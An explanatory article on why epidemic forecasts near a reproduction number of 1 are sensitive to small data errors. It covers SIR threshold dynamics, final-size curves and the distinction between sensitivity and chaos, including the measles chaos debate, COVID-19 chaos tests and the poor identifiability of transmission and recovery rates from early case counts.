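# Epidemic forecasts near a critical threshold: why small data errors can reverse the predicted outcome

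## What is an epidemic threshold, and why does a forecast depend on it?

An epidemic threshold is the point at which each case of an infectious disease infects one other person on average. This average is called the reproduction number, so the threshold is a reproduction number of 1. Infections multiply when the number is above 1 and die out when it is below. Measles in a population without immunity is far above the threshold, with usual estimates between 12 and 18, while seasonal influenza is close to it, at about 1.3.

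The threshold matters to forecasters because it separates growing epidemics from shrinking ones. A forecaster who estimates a reproduction number of 2.7 when the true value is 3 will get the case numbers wrong but still correctly predict growth. Near the threshold, an error of about the same proportion, such as estimating 0.95 when the true value is 1.05, would lead the forecaster to expect a growing epidemic to fade.

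### The SIR model

The theory goes back to Kermack and McKendrick's *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (1927), which showed that an epidemic can stop with many susceptible people left, because their density has fallen below a critical value. The usual explanations had been that a disease runs out of people to infect or that the microbe loses its virulence, but neither is necessary. The paper's general theory lets a person's infectiousness vary over the course of the illness. Most people know only its simplest special case, the SIR model, which has constant rates. Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, complain that later authors often cite the paper as if it contained only this case.

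SIR stands for three groups: susceptible people, who can still catch the infection; infectious people, who have it and can pass it on; and removed people, who have recovered with immunity or died. Write s and i for the susceptible and infectious shares of the population. Then:

ds/dt = −β·s·i

di/dt = β·s·i − γ·i

d(removed)/dt = γ·i

The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person meets per day closely enough to infect. Only a share s of those people can still catch the disease, so β is multiplied by s. Infectious people recover or die at the removal rate γ, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. The model leaves out births, travel and all differences between people, and it assumes that everyone mixes with everyone.

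Factoring i out of the middle equation gives di/dt = i·(β·s − γ). Infections rise if the bracket is positive and fall if it is negative, so an epidemic grows only if the susceptible share s is above the threshold γ/β.

*Stochastic epidemic models* (Britton, 2009) compares two runs of the equations, one on each side of the epidemic threshold. Both started with 1% of the population infectious and the rest susceptible, and had a removal rate of 1. With a transmission rate of 1.5, above the threshold, 58.3% of the population eventually caught the infection. With a rate of 0.5, below the threshold, only 0.9% caught it in addition to the initial 1%.

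The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. Each case makes β infectious contacts a day for 1/γ days. Once some people are immune, only a share s of those contacts can lead to infection, and the average drops to R0·s. This is the effective reproduction number, Rt, and the threshold condition is Rt > 1. Rt became popular with public health agencies during the COVID-19 pandemic because, as *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number* puts it, the number "maps nicely" to whether cases will rise, fall or hold steady. The formula Rt = R0·s is a simplification. *Infectious Disease Modeling*, a review article, notes that contact rates also change, for example through distancing, which changes Rt even if immunity stays the same.

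A disease with a high R0 can still be close to the epidemic threshold if most people are immune. *The statistics of epidemic transitions* (Drake, Brett and colleagues, 2019) works through an example with an R0 of 17, a value typical of measles, in which the critical level of vaccination is about 94.1%. If 95% of a population is immune, Rt is 17 × 0.05, or 0.85, and an imported case leads to few others. At 93% immunity, Rt is 1.19. An error of two percentage points in the vaccination register is therefore enough for a forecast to place this population on the wrong side of the threshold. That error changes Rt by 0.34, compared with only 0.04 for a disease with an R0 of 2.

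### How fast: the growth rate

A reproduction number counts infections per generation and carries no information about speed. For speed a forecaster needs the growth rate r, which in the SIR model is the bracket from before:

r = β·s − γ = γ·(Rt − 1)

As long as the susceptible share hardly changes, cases after t days are today's cases times exp(r·t), and they double every 0.69/r days.

If an infection lasts five days on average, γ is 0.2. At Rt = 2, the growth rate is 0.2 per day and cases double in three and a half days. At Rt = 1.05, the growth rate is 0.01 per day and cases take 69 days to double. At Rt = 0.95, they take 69 days to halve. Case numbers therefore change slowly near the threshold, a pattern that Drake and colleagues also derive for a model with births and vaccination. This makes it hard to tell which side of the threshold an epidemic is on, because in a week cases rise by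 only 7% at Rt = 1.05 and fall by only 7% at Rt = 0.95.

Converting between r and R requires an assumption about the time from one infection to the next. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* (2026) assumes that this interval always equals its mean, T, which gives R0 = exp(r·T). With an interval of five days and a growth rate of 0.2 per day, this formula gives a reproduction number of 2.72, while the SIR formula gives 2. With a growth rate of 0.01 per day, the two formulas give 1.051 and 1.05. They nearly agree close to the threshold because, as Diekmann and colleagues explain, R0 − 1 and r always have the same sign, whatever the course of infectiousness. A forecaster who gets the sign of the growth rate right therefore also gets the side of the threshold right, even with the wrong model of the disease.

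### Errors that compound and errors that change direction

Suppose a forecaster's growth rate is too high by a small amount δr. Forecast cases are then exp((r + δr)·t) times today's, where they should be exp(r·t) times today's, and the forecast is too high by a factor of

exp(δr·t)

If the estimated growth rate is 0.02 per day too high, the forecast is 1.3 times the true value after two weeks, 3.3 times after 60 days and 7.4 times after 100 days. In *The Uncertain Future in How a Virus Spreads*, Manrubia lists this kind of exponential amplification among the reasons the severity of epidemics is so hard to predict.

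The formula does not contain the true growth rate r, so the factor is the same whether the epidemic is growing, shrinking or holding steady. Compounding is therefore not specific to the threshold. It does require the error to be in the growth rate. An error in today's case count does much less harm, because a count that is 10% too high makes the forecast 10% too high at every later date, as long as growth stays exponential.

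What belongs to the threshold is the change of sign. Start with 1,000 daily cases and let two forecasters disagree about R by 5% either way, one pair of them around R = 2 and another around R = 1. After five generations of infection:

| Forecasters' values of R | Higher forecast | Lower forecast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 1.9 | 40,800 | 24,800 | 1.65 |
| 1.05 and 0.95 | 1,280 | 770 | 1.65 |

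The two forecasts differ by the same proportion in both cases. But a hospital manager would respond to 40,800 daily cases in much the same way as to 24,800, by clearing every available bed. At 1,280 the manager would be planning for a rising epidemic, and at 770 for a falling one. If nothing else changes, the gap keeps widening. After 20 generations, which is 100 days for an infection with a five-day generation, R = 1.05 gives about 2,650 daily cases and R = 0.95 gives about 360.

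Errors grow no faster near the threshold than elsewhere, and the numbers of cases involved are smaller. Small errors matter more there only because they can change whether the forecast predicts growth or decline.

### How large: the final size

Exponential growth cannot last, because the epidemic uses up susceptible people. How many people catch the infection before it ends? The share, z, is the final size, and the SIR equations give it without any need to follow the epidemic day by day. Dividing the first equation by the third gives the rate at which the susceptible share falls as the removed share rises, and that rate is −R0·s. It follows that s shrinks by a factor of exp(−R0·z) over the whole epidemic. At the end nobody is infectious, so the people still susceptible make up a share 1 − z. If almost everyone was susceptible at the start, then

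z = 1 − exp(−R0·z)

In Britton's more intuitive interpretation, a person who stays uninfected has escaped the combined pressure from everyone who caught the disease. That pressure is R0·z, and the probability of escaping it is exp(−R0·z).

Zero always solves the equation. For R0 above 1 there is also a positive solution, and this is the size of the epidemic. It climbs very unevenly. Raising R0 from 1.0 to 1.1 takes the final size from 0 to about 17.6% of the population. Raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.1 takes it from about 79.7% to 82.2%. The slope of the curve is

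dz/dR0 = z·(1 − z) / (1 − R0·(1 − z))

which is 2 just above the threshold and about 0.27 at R0 = 2. A given small error in R0 therefore does about seven times as much damage to the predicted size just above the threshold as it does at 2.

The slope of 2 already appears in the 1927 paper. The final-size equation can be written as −ln(1 − z) = R0·z. For small z, the left side is approximately z + z²/2, so dividing by z gives 1 + z/2 ≈ R0, or z ≈ 2·(R0 − 1). Kermack and McKendrick stated the result in terms of population density. If the density starts slightly above the threshold, the epidemic removes twice the excess, leaving the susceptible population as far below the threshold as it started above it. The epidemic overshoots because the people who are infectious when the threshold is reached go on infecting others. The textbook version in *The Threshold Theorem of epidemiology* requires the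 excess to be small compared with the threshold, and the approximation quickly becomes less accurate as the excess grows. At R0 = 1.1 it gives a final size of 20%, while the exact value is 17.6%.

This curve is steep but continuous. At R0 = 1.01 the final size is about 2%, and at 1.001 it is about 0.2%. In the plain SIR model, then, a slight error can change the forecast from no epidemic to a small one, but not to a catastrophe. Drake and colleagues similarly describe the threshold transition for diseases that persist in a population as "not abrupt, but piecewise continuous", with the average level of infection staying close to zero after a small change in the parameters. Real jumps require mechanisms that the plain model lacks. Chance can also end an outbreak that is above the threshold.

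Kermack and McKendrick are not quite consistent about how large an epidemic is just above the threshold. In one passage, a population slightly above it has "a small epidemic", but on the next page a slight rise in density or infectivity may set off a large one. Perhaps the first passage refers to the share of the population infected and the second to the number of people. An epidemic that infects two percent of a city of ten million causes nearly 200,000 infections, where a forecaster with an R0 of 0.99 would have expected hardly any.

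The starting conditions also matter more near the threshold than far from it. *SIR Model with Stochastic Transmission* (2020) proves that the final size depends continuously on the share of people infected at the start, so an epidemic with mild early growth stays small if it starts from few enough infections. Britton's fuller version of the final-size equation includes this starting share, ε, and gives the final size z as the solution of 1 − z = (1 − ε)·exp(−R0·z). At exactly R0 = 1, starting with 1% infected leads to a final size of 13.5%, and starting with 0.01% infected leads to 1.4%. At R0 = 2, starting with 1% infected raises the final size of 79.7% by only about a third of a percentage point.

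### Growth, size and the value of an intervention

A reversed forecast can mean that the prediction changed from growth to decline, from a large outbreak to a small one, or from a useful intervention to a useless one. These changes happen at different parameter values.

Growth turns into decline at Rt = 1. Outbreak size has no such natural threshold, so someone has to choose one. If hospitals can cope with an epidemic that infects up to 10% of the population, the threshold is an R0 of about 1.05. Estimates of 1.03 and 1.08 both imply growth, but they give final sizes of 5.8% and 14.4%, and hospitals could cope with only the first.

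Interventions are more complicated, because what counts is the difference between two epidemics, one with the measure and one without. Consider a measure that cuts transmission by 10% for the whole epidemic. The final-size equation gives:

| R0 without the measure | Final size without it | Final size with it | Share of population spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 1.05 | 9.4% | 0% | 9.4 points |
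| 1.15 | 24.9% | 6.7% | 18.2 points |
| 1.5 | 58.3% | 46.9% | 11.4 points |
| 2.0 | 79.7% | 73.2% | 6.5 points |

The measure is pointless just below the threshold, because there is no epidemic to prevent. Slightly above the threshold, it prevents the epidemic. It spares the most people at a slightly higher R0, beyond which its benefit declines. An error of 0.1 in R0 can therefore make the same measure look worthless or decisive, and if no epidemic occurs, it is hard to tell afterwards which it was.

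In *Epidemic Forecast Follies*, Krapivsky and Redner report a much larger effect. Their model epidemic starts with one infected person and a reproduction number of 2.5. After each incubation period, tightening controls multiply the reproduction number by a random factor, until the reproduction number reaches 1. With factors between 0.9 and 1, the epidemic typically lasts about 18 periods and infects about 10,000 people. With factors between 0.95 and 1, it typically lasts about 36 periods and infects about 70 million people, or 7,000 times as many.

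The second strategy's average reduction per period is 2.5%, half the first's 5%, so Krapivsky and Redner understate the difference when they call it "slightly less effective". Their model also never runs out of susceptible people, and its largest outbreaks, at around a trillion infections, exceed the world's population. The factor of 7,000 is calculated correctly, but it comes from compound growth while the reproduction number stays above 1 for twice as long, so it isn't evidence of a jump at the threshold.

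### Why so many forecasts are made near the threshold

Small data errors near Rt = 1 matter in practice because any epidemic that grows and then declines has to cross that threshold. In the SIR model, it crosses when the susceptible share of the population has fallen to 1/R0. The number of infectious people peaks at the same moment, which is when people most want to know what will happen next.

Human behaviour may also keep epidemics near the threshold. Manrubia and Zanette (2022), in *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)*, simulated a population in which people take fewer risks as infections rise, and regain confidence each time they expose themselves without getting infected. When confidence returned slowly, the epidemic came in a single wave. When it returned quickly, there were several waves, nine in one run with ten million people, and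 the reproduction number R, averaged over the epidemic, came close to 1. A high R leads to more infections, which make people more cautious, and their caution lowers R. Manrubia and Zanette point out that R stayed around 1 across the world after the first few waves of COVID-19. Their simulation shows that individual caution could be enough to cause this, but not that it did, because governments were also tightening and loosening restrictions in response to the same infections.

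### Forecasts and scenarios

A model run that turns out wrong is a failed forecast only if it was meant to predict what would happen. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) defines a forecast as an unconditional prediction of what the forecaster expects to happen, with all the uncertainty included. A scenario projection describes what would happen if certain conditions held, usually without estimating how likely they are to hold. British government advisers make finer distinctions, which Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London set out at a workshop covered in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*. In their usage, a projection extends the current situation with all parameters constant, a scenario assumes some parameters change, and a nowcast estimates the present, which is also uncertain because testing is incomplete.

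The distinction matters most when Rt is near 1. A projection with Rt fixed at 1.05 shows rising cases. If people then become a little more careful and Rt drops to 0.95, cases fall, but the projection was still correct for the Rt it assumed. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has collected months-ahead projections from many teams since December 2020. Its scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average before unexpected variants invalidated their assumptions, according to *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*.

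Runge and colleagues argue that a set of scenarios can become a forecast if it covers the important uncertainties and each scenario gets a probability. Near the threshold, however, the average forecast can be far from every scenario. If R = 1.05 and R = 0.95 get equal weight, for example, the average after 20 generations is about 1,500 daily cases, which neither scenario predicts.

For decisions, Runge and colleagues put most weight on designs that pair each available intervention with different values of an uncertain quantity such as R0, to check whether the ranking of the interventions changes. It easily can near the threshold. Suppose a cheap measure cuts transmission by 5% and an expensive one by 20%. If R0 is 1.04, either measure prevents the epidemic, so the cheap one is the better choice. If R0 is 1.15, the cheap measure leaves an epidemic that infects about 16% of the population,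 while the expensive one still prevents it.

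## Is an epidemic near its threshold chaotic?

Forecasts of an epidemic near its threshold are sensitive to small errors, but the SIR model is not chaotic, near the threshold or anywhere else. A system is chaotic if it follows fixed rules with no randomness, stays within bounds, and tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. The weather is the best-known example. Chaos can also occur in models of diseases such as measles, which come back year after year.

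The usual measure of chaos is the Lyapunov exponent, λ, the rate at which nearby paths separate. Run a model twice from starting states a small distance d₀ apart. After a time t, the distance is on average about

d(t) = d₀·exp(λ·t)

The two runs drift apart if λ is positive and converge if it is negative. A model with several variables has several exponents, and the largest determines whether the model is chaotic. *Measuring algorithmic complexity in chaotic lasers* (2019) gives 1/λ, the time an error takes to grow 2.7-fold, as the usual estimate of the prediction horizon. That estimate is generally too long because it ignores noise.

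A chaotic system must stay within bounds. While an epidemic grows exponentially, an error in the initial case count grows too, but it stays the same percentage of the total. In a chaotic system, the total does not grow along with the error, so the error eventually becomes as large as the system's own fluctuations and makes the forecast worthless.

### Why the SIR model settles

The SIR model with constant rates cannot be chaotic. The susceptible, infectious and removed shares add up to 1, so the model has only two independent variables and each of its states is a point on a plane. Paths on this plane cannot cross, so they cannot tangle endlessly as chaos requires, a result known as the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem. The model has no cycles either, because the susceptible share can only fall. Infections eventually die out, and every run settles into a constant state.

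The exponents confirm that the epidemic is not chaotic, since chaos requires a positive one. If R0 is 2 and infections last five days on average, about 20% of the population is still susceptible when the epidemic ends, and any remaining difference in infections shrinks at a rate of 0.12 per day. A difference in the susceptible share stays constant because no infections remain to change it. The two exponents are therefore −0.12 and 0, neither of which is positive.

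Differences in the number of infections grow exponentially, at the epidemic's growth rate r, as long as the epidemic is growing. At r = 0.2 per day they grow 2.7-fold in five days, but at r = 0.01 per day the same increase takes 100 days. This temporary resemblance to chaos is therefore weakest near the threshold.

Adding births doesn't produce chaos either, as long as the rates stay constant. Earn, Rohani and colleagues (2000) note in *A Simple Model for Complex Dynamical Transitions in Epidemics* that a standard measles model with births and constant rates settles at a steady level of infection whenever R0 is above 1.

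### "Not chaotic" and "close to chaotic"

In *Predictability*, a study of COVID-19 forecasts, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) compare epidemics to the weather but call epidemics "not chaotic". They write that epidemics amplify small differences because they grow exponentially, and that they are sensitive to small changes in parameters. The distinction between chaos and sensitivity to parameters matters because, in their formula for an epidemic under lockdown, the starting number of infections only multiplies the whole expression, while the transmission, recovery and confinement rates are in the exponent, where errors compound.

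Their wording is right, but their abstract goes further and calls exponentially growing dynamics "intrinsically unpredictable". Anyone who knew the rates exactly could calculate the entire curve from the paper's formula. Their fit to Spanish data demonstrates parameter uncertainty, since the rates cannot be estimated precisely enough from the growing phase of an epidemic.

Gandolfi, Aspri and colleagues (2021), in *A new threshold reveals the uncertainty about the effect of school opening*, warn of "close to chaotic behaviors". They argue that two systems with similar initial data can develop very differently if only one of them crosses a critical threshold. Taken literally, "close to chaotic" would mean that the largest Lyapunov exponent is near zero, but they do not calculate one, and their basic model is an SIR model with two groups of people, which settles to a steady state. "Boundary"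 is a better term for what they describe. Two paths on opposite sides of a boundary separate once and then settle, whereas paths in a chaotic system keep separating, even after they happen to come close again.

### What the starting values change

The initial conditions of an SIR run are the numbers of infectious and susceptible people, and errors in the two have very different effects.

Doubling the initial infections makes the early part of the curve arrive one doubling time earlier, which is about 3.5 days at r = 0.2 per day and 69 days at r = 0.01. So a forecaster who counts only half of the infections will predict a fast epidemic a few days too late and a slow one more than two months too late. In an epidemic with R0 = 1.05 and five-day infections, infections peak after about 610 days if one person in 100,000 is infectious at the start and after about 540 days if two are, but the final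 size hardly changes.

A small difference in the susceptible share can determine whether infections grow or decline. With R0 = 2, infections grow only if more than half of the population is susceptible. A share of 0.49 gives a reproduction number of 0.98, and a share of 0.51 gives 1.02. In a city of a million people with ten initial infections, the SIR equations give a total of just under 500 infections at the lower share and about 20,000, roughly forty times as many, at the higher.

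Even so, the difference takes a long time to appear. If infections last five days, the larger outbreak peaks after almost two and a half years, with only about 100 people infectious at once. Over that period, births and fading immunity could easily change the susceptible share by more than the two percentage points that separated the forecasts.

### Where chaos can arise

The standard models of measles add two things that the SIR model lacks: births, which supply new susceptible people, and a transmission rate that changes with the seasons, mainly because children mix more during school terms. They usually also include an exposed stage, for people who have caught the infection but cannot yet pass it on. This makes them SEIR models. In the version Earn and colleagues use,

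dS/dt = ν − (β(t)·I + μ)·S

dE/dt = β(t)·I·S − (σ + μ)·E

dI/dt = σ·E − (γ + μ)·I

Here ν is the birth rate, μ is the death rate, and the transmission rate β(t) rises and falls over the year. For measles, they set the exposed stage (1/σ) to eight days and the infectious stage (1/γ) to five.

Measles has a very high R0, but immunity keeps it near the threshold. A disease that neither dies out nor grows without limit over decades must have an effective reproduction number that averages about 1. In *Long-term dynamics of measles in London*, Becker, Wesolowski and colleagues (2019) estimate an R0 of 29 for the city, which puts the threshold at a susceptible share of only 3.4%. *Effects of quasiperiodic forcing in epidemic models* (2016) gives the threshold as a susceptible share of 1/R0(t). Because R0(t) changes with the season, the threshold does too, and measles crosses it repeatedly.

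Each crossing of the threshold depends on how many susceptible people the previous outbreak left. A large epidemic infects most of the susceptible children, so the next school year may bring only a few cases, while births add more susceptible children for the year after. With weak seasonal changes, the model repeats every year or every two years. As the changes become stronger, the cycle repeatedly doubles in length, and after infinitely many doublings the model becomes chaotic. A small difference in the number of people still susceptible this year then changes the size of next year's epidemic, which in turn changes how many remain susceptible, and this continues from year to year.

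### The dispute over the measles records

Olsen, Truty and Schaffer (1988), in *Oscillations and chaos in epidemics*, analysed records of six childhood diseases in Copenhagen and found signs of chaos in measles, mumps and rubella. Chickenpox looked like an annual cycle with noise. Olsen and Schaffer (1990), in *Chaos versus noisy periodicity*, compared three explanations for irregular epidemics: random shocks to a stable equilibrium, random shocks to a two-year cycle, and irregularity produced by the disease dynamics themselves. They concluded that measles epidemics are "inherently chaotic".

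Part of the case for chaos rested on models that needed transmission to vary strongly with the seasons. Most of them let transmission vary as a sine wave, 28% above and below its average, which does produce chaos. Earn and colleagues calculate that this variation is about three times too strong, because a realistic pattern of school terms and holidays corresponds to a sine wave with an amplitude of only about 8%.

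Rand and Wilson proposed a way around this problem in 1991, which Sidorowich explains in *Repellors attract attention* (1992). At realistic transmission rates, their model has a stable, regular cycle surrounded by a chaotic repellor. The repellor is a set of irregular paths that the system would follow forever if it started exactly on them, but the slightest push makes it leave. When infections are rare, chance events knock the epidemic off its regular cycle. It would return after wandering erratically near the repellor, but further chance events keep it wandering. The resulting paths have positive Lyapunov exponents, although the same model without chance would be regular. *Exciting chaos with noise* describes a related mechanism in which random disturbances make an SEIR model chaotic at parameter values where it otherwise is not.

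Sidorowich reported that almost everyone agreed on a positive exponent for the measles data, but that agreement did not last. Ellner, Gallant and Theiler (1995), in *Detecting nonlinearity and chaos in epidemic data*, pointed out two faults in the common method, which looks for similar stretches in a record and measures how quickly they diverge. Random disturbances also make similar stretches diverge, so noise can look like chaos. Seasonal change can look like chaos too, because a stretch from March and a stretch from September may look alike but will diverge as different seasons follow.

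To remove both faults, they fitted a statistical model that allowed for noise and included the time of year. The exponents for monthly measles cases changed sign in all four cities they compared:

| City | Without time of year | With time of year |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | +0.09 | −0.11 |
| New York | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Detroit | +0.025 | −0.05 |
| Copenhagen | +0.06 | −0.01 |

In quarterly data, all 12 measles records had negative exponents, and so did nine of the ten records of mumps, rubella and chickenpox. The exception was mumps in New York, at +0.01. Ellner had previously found weak chaos in measles, and the paper withdraws that conclusion. But it gives no standard errors, and many of the exponents are close to zero.

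Ellner, Bailey and colleagues (1996), in *Noise and Nonlinearity in Epidemics*, calculated confidence intervals for the Lyapunov exponent using a better model, which tracked the number of susceptible people. In four out of five cities, the interval included zero. They also calculated exponents over short periods, and about half were positive and half negative. Measles switched between phases that amplified random shocks and phases that damped them. The published version, *Noise and Nonlinearity in Measles Epidemics* (1998), reports statistically significant short-term chaos in every record. Here "close to chaotic" is literally true. A forecaster needs to know whether errors are growing now, which a single yes or no for the whole record doesn't show.

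Earn and colleagues used the birth rate as a simpler explanation for much of the irregularity. In their model, halving the number of new susceptible people, through fewer births or more vaccination, has the same effect on the pattern of epidemics as halving the transmission rate. London's epidemics were roughly annual while births were high before 1950, then came every two years, and became irregular after vaccination started in 1968. At low effective transmission, the model has several stable cycles of different lengths. The starting state determines which cycle it follows, and chance can shift it from one to another. The same reasoning applies to the irregular epidemics in New York and Baltimore during the Depression, when few children were born.

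The evidence for chaos has since become stronger, at least for the United States. In *Persistent Chaos of Measles Epidemics in the Prevaccination United States*, Dalziel, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2016) fitted the same model to 40 American cities from 1920 to 1940 and 40 cities in England and Wales from 1944 to 1964. Most of the American cities had a positive Lyapunov exponent, which indicates chaos, while all the cities in England and Wales had a negative one. The difference was caused by a slightly longer summer period of low transmission in the United States, probably because of longer school holidays, although the researchers had no records of holiday dates to check this.

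These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. Dalziel and colleagues calculated the exponents of a fitted model, and their American data come from years of low birth rates, when Earn and colleagues also expected irregular epidemics. When Dalziel and colleagues added chance to their model, runs for the same American city settled into several distinct rhythms, much as they would if chance were moving the epidemic between coexisting cycles. There is strong evidence that epidemics in these cities are sensitive to their starting state, but it is less clear whether all of this sensitivity should be called deterministic chaos.

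### How far ahead measles was predictable

Becker and colleagues estimated an exponent of −0.04 for London between 1897 and 1991, with a range from −0.28 to 0.11, and found no evidence of chaos. They also ran their model forward for 4,877 weeks, or 93 years, from a single starting state, and it stayed close to the record for most of that time. Nobody could have made this forecast in 1897, because the model used birth rates from the whole period and parameters fitted to the same record. It also needed a 38% drop in contacts during the 1918 influenza pandemic to reproduce a change of rhythm around 1920. But the close match shows that small errors died away, since in a chaotic system they would have grown enough to ruin it in less than 93 years.

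For American cities, Dalziel and colleagues could reproduce 20 years of epidemics only by starting from the right numbers of susceptible and infectious people. Slightly different numbers produced a different rhythm of epidemics, and no data could determine the numbers precisely enough, so the researchers rule out long-range forecasts. Shorter forecasts are feasible, and *Comparing and linking machine learning and semi-mechanistic models* (2022) tests some for New York from two to 16 weeks ahead. In the five cities that Ellner, Bailey and colleagues studied, measles was fairly predictable six months ahead, although on average at least 23% of the variation was unpredictable.

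### Tests on COVID-19 data

COVID-19 has a much shorter record, which makes it hard to test for chaos. *Periodic recurrent waves of Covid-19 epidemics and vaccination campaign* (2022) notes that the classical Lyapunov exponent requires a very long series from a system that has settled into its long-term behaviour. It instead calculates exponents over windows that start at 32 to 56 days, and treats a change from negative to positive as the start of a new phase. Over so short a period, ordinary exponential growth is enough to make the exponent positive, so a positive value may be a useful sign of a new wave but is not evidence of chaos.

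Sapkota, Karwowski and colleagues (2021), in *The Chaotic Behavior of the Spread of Infection During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, used a different method, the 0–1 test, which gives a value near 1 for chaotic data and near 0 for regular data. They counted scores of 0.9 or higher as chaotic. Daily cases in 2020 reached that score in 118 of 213 countries and territories, but not in the United States as a whole. A follow-up on Japan by Sapkota, Murata and colleagues (2022) classified 36 of 47 prefectures as chaotic. The exceptions included Tokyo, Osaka and other populous prefectures, and the country as a whole scored only 0.45.

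Noise explains this pattern better than chaos does. Random data also score near 1 on the test. Daily counts in a small prefecture fluctuate because a few cases make a large difference, and these fluctuations average out in Tokyo or in national totals. The test classified 68% of developing countries as chaotic and 14% of developed ones, as one would expect if irregular reporting raised the score. Sapkota and colleagues recommended checking their 2021 results with Lyapunov exponents. Until someone separates the noise from the dynamics, the results provide little evidence about whether COVID-19 was chaotic.

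### Three kinds of error growth

Better data help in different ways, depending on why a forecast goes wrong.

If the growth rate is wrong by 0.02 per day, the forecast is wrong by a factor of two after 35 days. Halving the error in the growth rate to 0.01 per day doubles this time to 69 days.

A forecast of a chaotic system can fail even when its rates are exactly right, because a small error in the starting state grows over time. Suppose the error's growth rate, λ, is 0.02 per day and the initial error is 1% of the normal range of fluctuations. The error would fill the whole range after about 230 days. Each halving of the initial error would add only about 35 days, so useful forecasts over very long periods would require impossibly good data.

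Near a boundary between two outcomes, a forecast predicts the wrong outcome only if the error is large enough to move the estimate across the boundary. In the population with R0 = 2 and a true susceptible share of 0.51, the reproduction number is 1.02. A survey that puts the susceptible share 1.5 percentage points too low gives a reproduction number of 0.99 and a forecast of decline. With half that error, the estimate is 1.005, which correctly predicts growth.

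| Cause of the error | How it grows | Effect of halving it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong growth rate | By a factor of exp(δr·t) while growth is exponential | Doubles the useful forecast time |
| Chaos | As exp(λ·t), until it fills the range of fluctuations | Adds a fixed time, ln 2/λ |
| Boundary between outcomes | Two paths separate once, then each settles | May put the forecast on the right side |

A forecast of a single epidemic near its threshold can fail because the estimated growth rate is wrong, and even a small error can put the estimate on the wrong side of the boundary between growth and decline. More precise data can help with both problems. Boundaries are harder to deal with in the measles model of Earn and colleagues at low transmission, where the starting states that lead to different epidemic cycles are finely intermixed. Halving the error in the starting state may still leave several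 cycles possible.

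## Why do noisy case counts fit many different epidemics?

Forecasters usually estimate the transmission rate β and the removal rate γ by fitting a model to case counts. They try many pairs of values and keep the pair whose curve comes closest to the data. Early in an epidemic, very different pairs fit almost equally well, so noise in the counts can determine which pair fits best.

A model is structurally identifiable if perfect data would leave only one possible set of parameter values. Such a model can still lack practical identifiability, which means that real data are too noisy and limited to narrow the values down. *A comparative study of simulation-based inference methods for epidemic models* explains that in a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with prior assumptions, a posterior distribution that remains broad or flat is a sign of poor identifiability.

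### Why early cases reveal only a difference

At the start of an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at the rate β − γ. If a share i₀ of a population of N people is infectious on day 0, the number of new infections per day is about

N·β·i₀·exp((β − γ)·t)

The curve's growth rate gives β − γ, and its height gives β·i₀. A forecaster who doesn't know i₀ cannot get β from the height, because doubling β and halving i₀ leaves the height unchanged. Even perfect data from this phase would then leave the individual values of β and γ undetermined. They can be separated later, when susceptible people become scarcer and the curve bends, but at first the bend is too slight to distinguish from the noise.

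An epidemic with transmission rate β = 0.21 and recovery rate γ = 0.07 per day has an R0 of 3. Infections initially grow at a rate of 0.14 per day, doubling about every five days. With β = 0.28 and γ = 0.14, they grow just as fast, but R0 is only 2. People in the second epidemic infect others faster but stay infectious for about one week instead of two. On a plot of β against γ, all pairs with the same difference lie on a straight line. This line is called a ridge because all the pairs on it fit the case counts almost equally well.

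### A thousand fits to one epidemic

Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, measured how widely estimates can spread along the ridge. They simulated an epidemic with β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07 in a city of ten million people, starting from one infection, to resemble New York before its lockdown in March 2020. Then, 1,000 times, they added random noise to the daily infections and fitted the SIR model. The estimates lay close to the ridge, but their R0 values ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, when the true value was 3, even though the data continued until more than half of the population had been infected.

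For illustration, Melikechi and colleagues chose noise with a standard deviation of about 31,600 infections on every day of the epidemic. That is about a tenth of the daily infections at the peak, but twice the roughly 15,000 infections on day 80, so the early counts contained almost no information. If the counts had varied only by Poisson chance, with a variance equal to the mean, the first 80 days would have been enough to estimate R0 with a standard error of about 0.2. But this precision also depends on knowing, as real forecasters do not, that the epidemic started from exactly one infection and that every infection was counted.

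Melikechi and colleagues also fitted the model to New York's reported cases from 29 February to 14 March 2020. Nobody knew what share of infections the tests were finding, so they repeated the fit for a range of assumed shares:

| Assumed share of infections reported | β | γ | β − γ | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.69 | 19.03 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 5% | 4.82 | 4.22 | 0.60 | 1.14 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.58 | 0.62 | 1.39 |
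| 25% | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 3.58 |

The growth rate hardly changes, while R0 goes from just above the epidemic threshold to a value typical of a fast pandemic. The first row implies that people stay infectious for only 76 minutes. Melikechi and colleagues rule out such values as biologically unrealistic, a judgment that requires knowledge from outside the case counts.

### How weak the signal is near the threshold

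How different are two epidemics on the same ridge? Suppose β and γ change so that the pair moves a distance ε on the plot. Melikechi and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for the resulting change in the epidemic's path, measured as a share of the population:

ε·(exp(δ·t) − 1)·i₀ / (δ·√2), where δ = β − γ

The change is smallest when β and γ both rise or both fall by ε/√2. The growth rate δ and the number of infectious people then stay the same. Only the number of people who have already caught the infection differs, because new infections are proportional to β. The derivation assumes that almost everyone is still susceptible, and in simulations the bound held until about 80% of the way to the peak.

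Close to the threshold, δ is small, so exp(δ·t) − 1 is approximately δ·t and the bound becomes ε·t·i₀/√2. The signal that distinguishes the two epidemics therefore grows linearly with time rather than exponentially. After 60 days, the factor (exp(δ·t) − 1)/δ is about 31,800 at δ = 0.14 and only 82 at δ = 0.01. For the same starting infections and ε, the signal is almost 400 times weaker in the slow epidemic.

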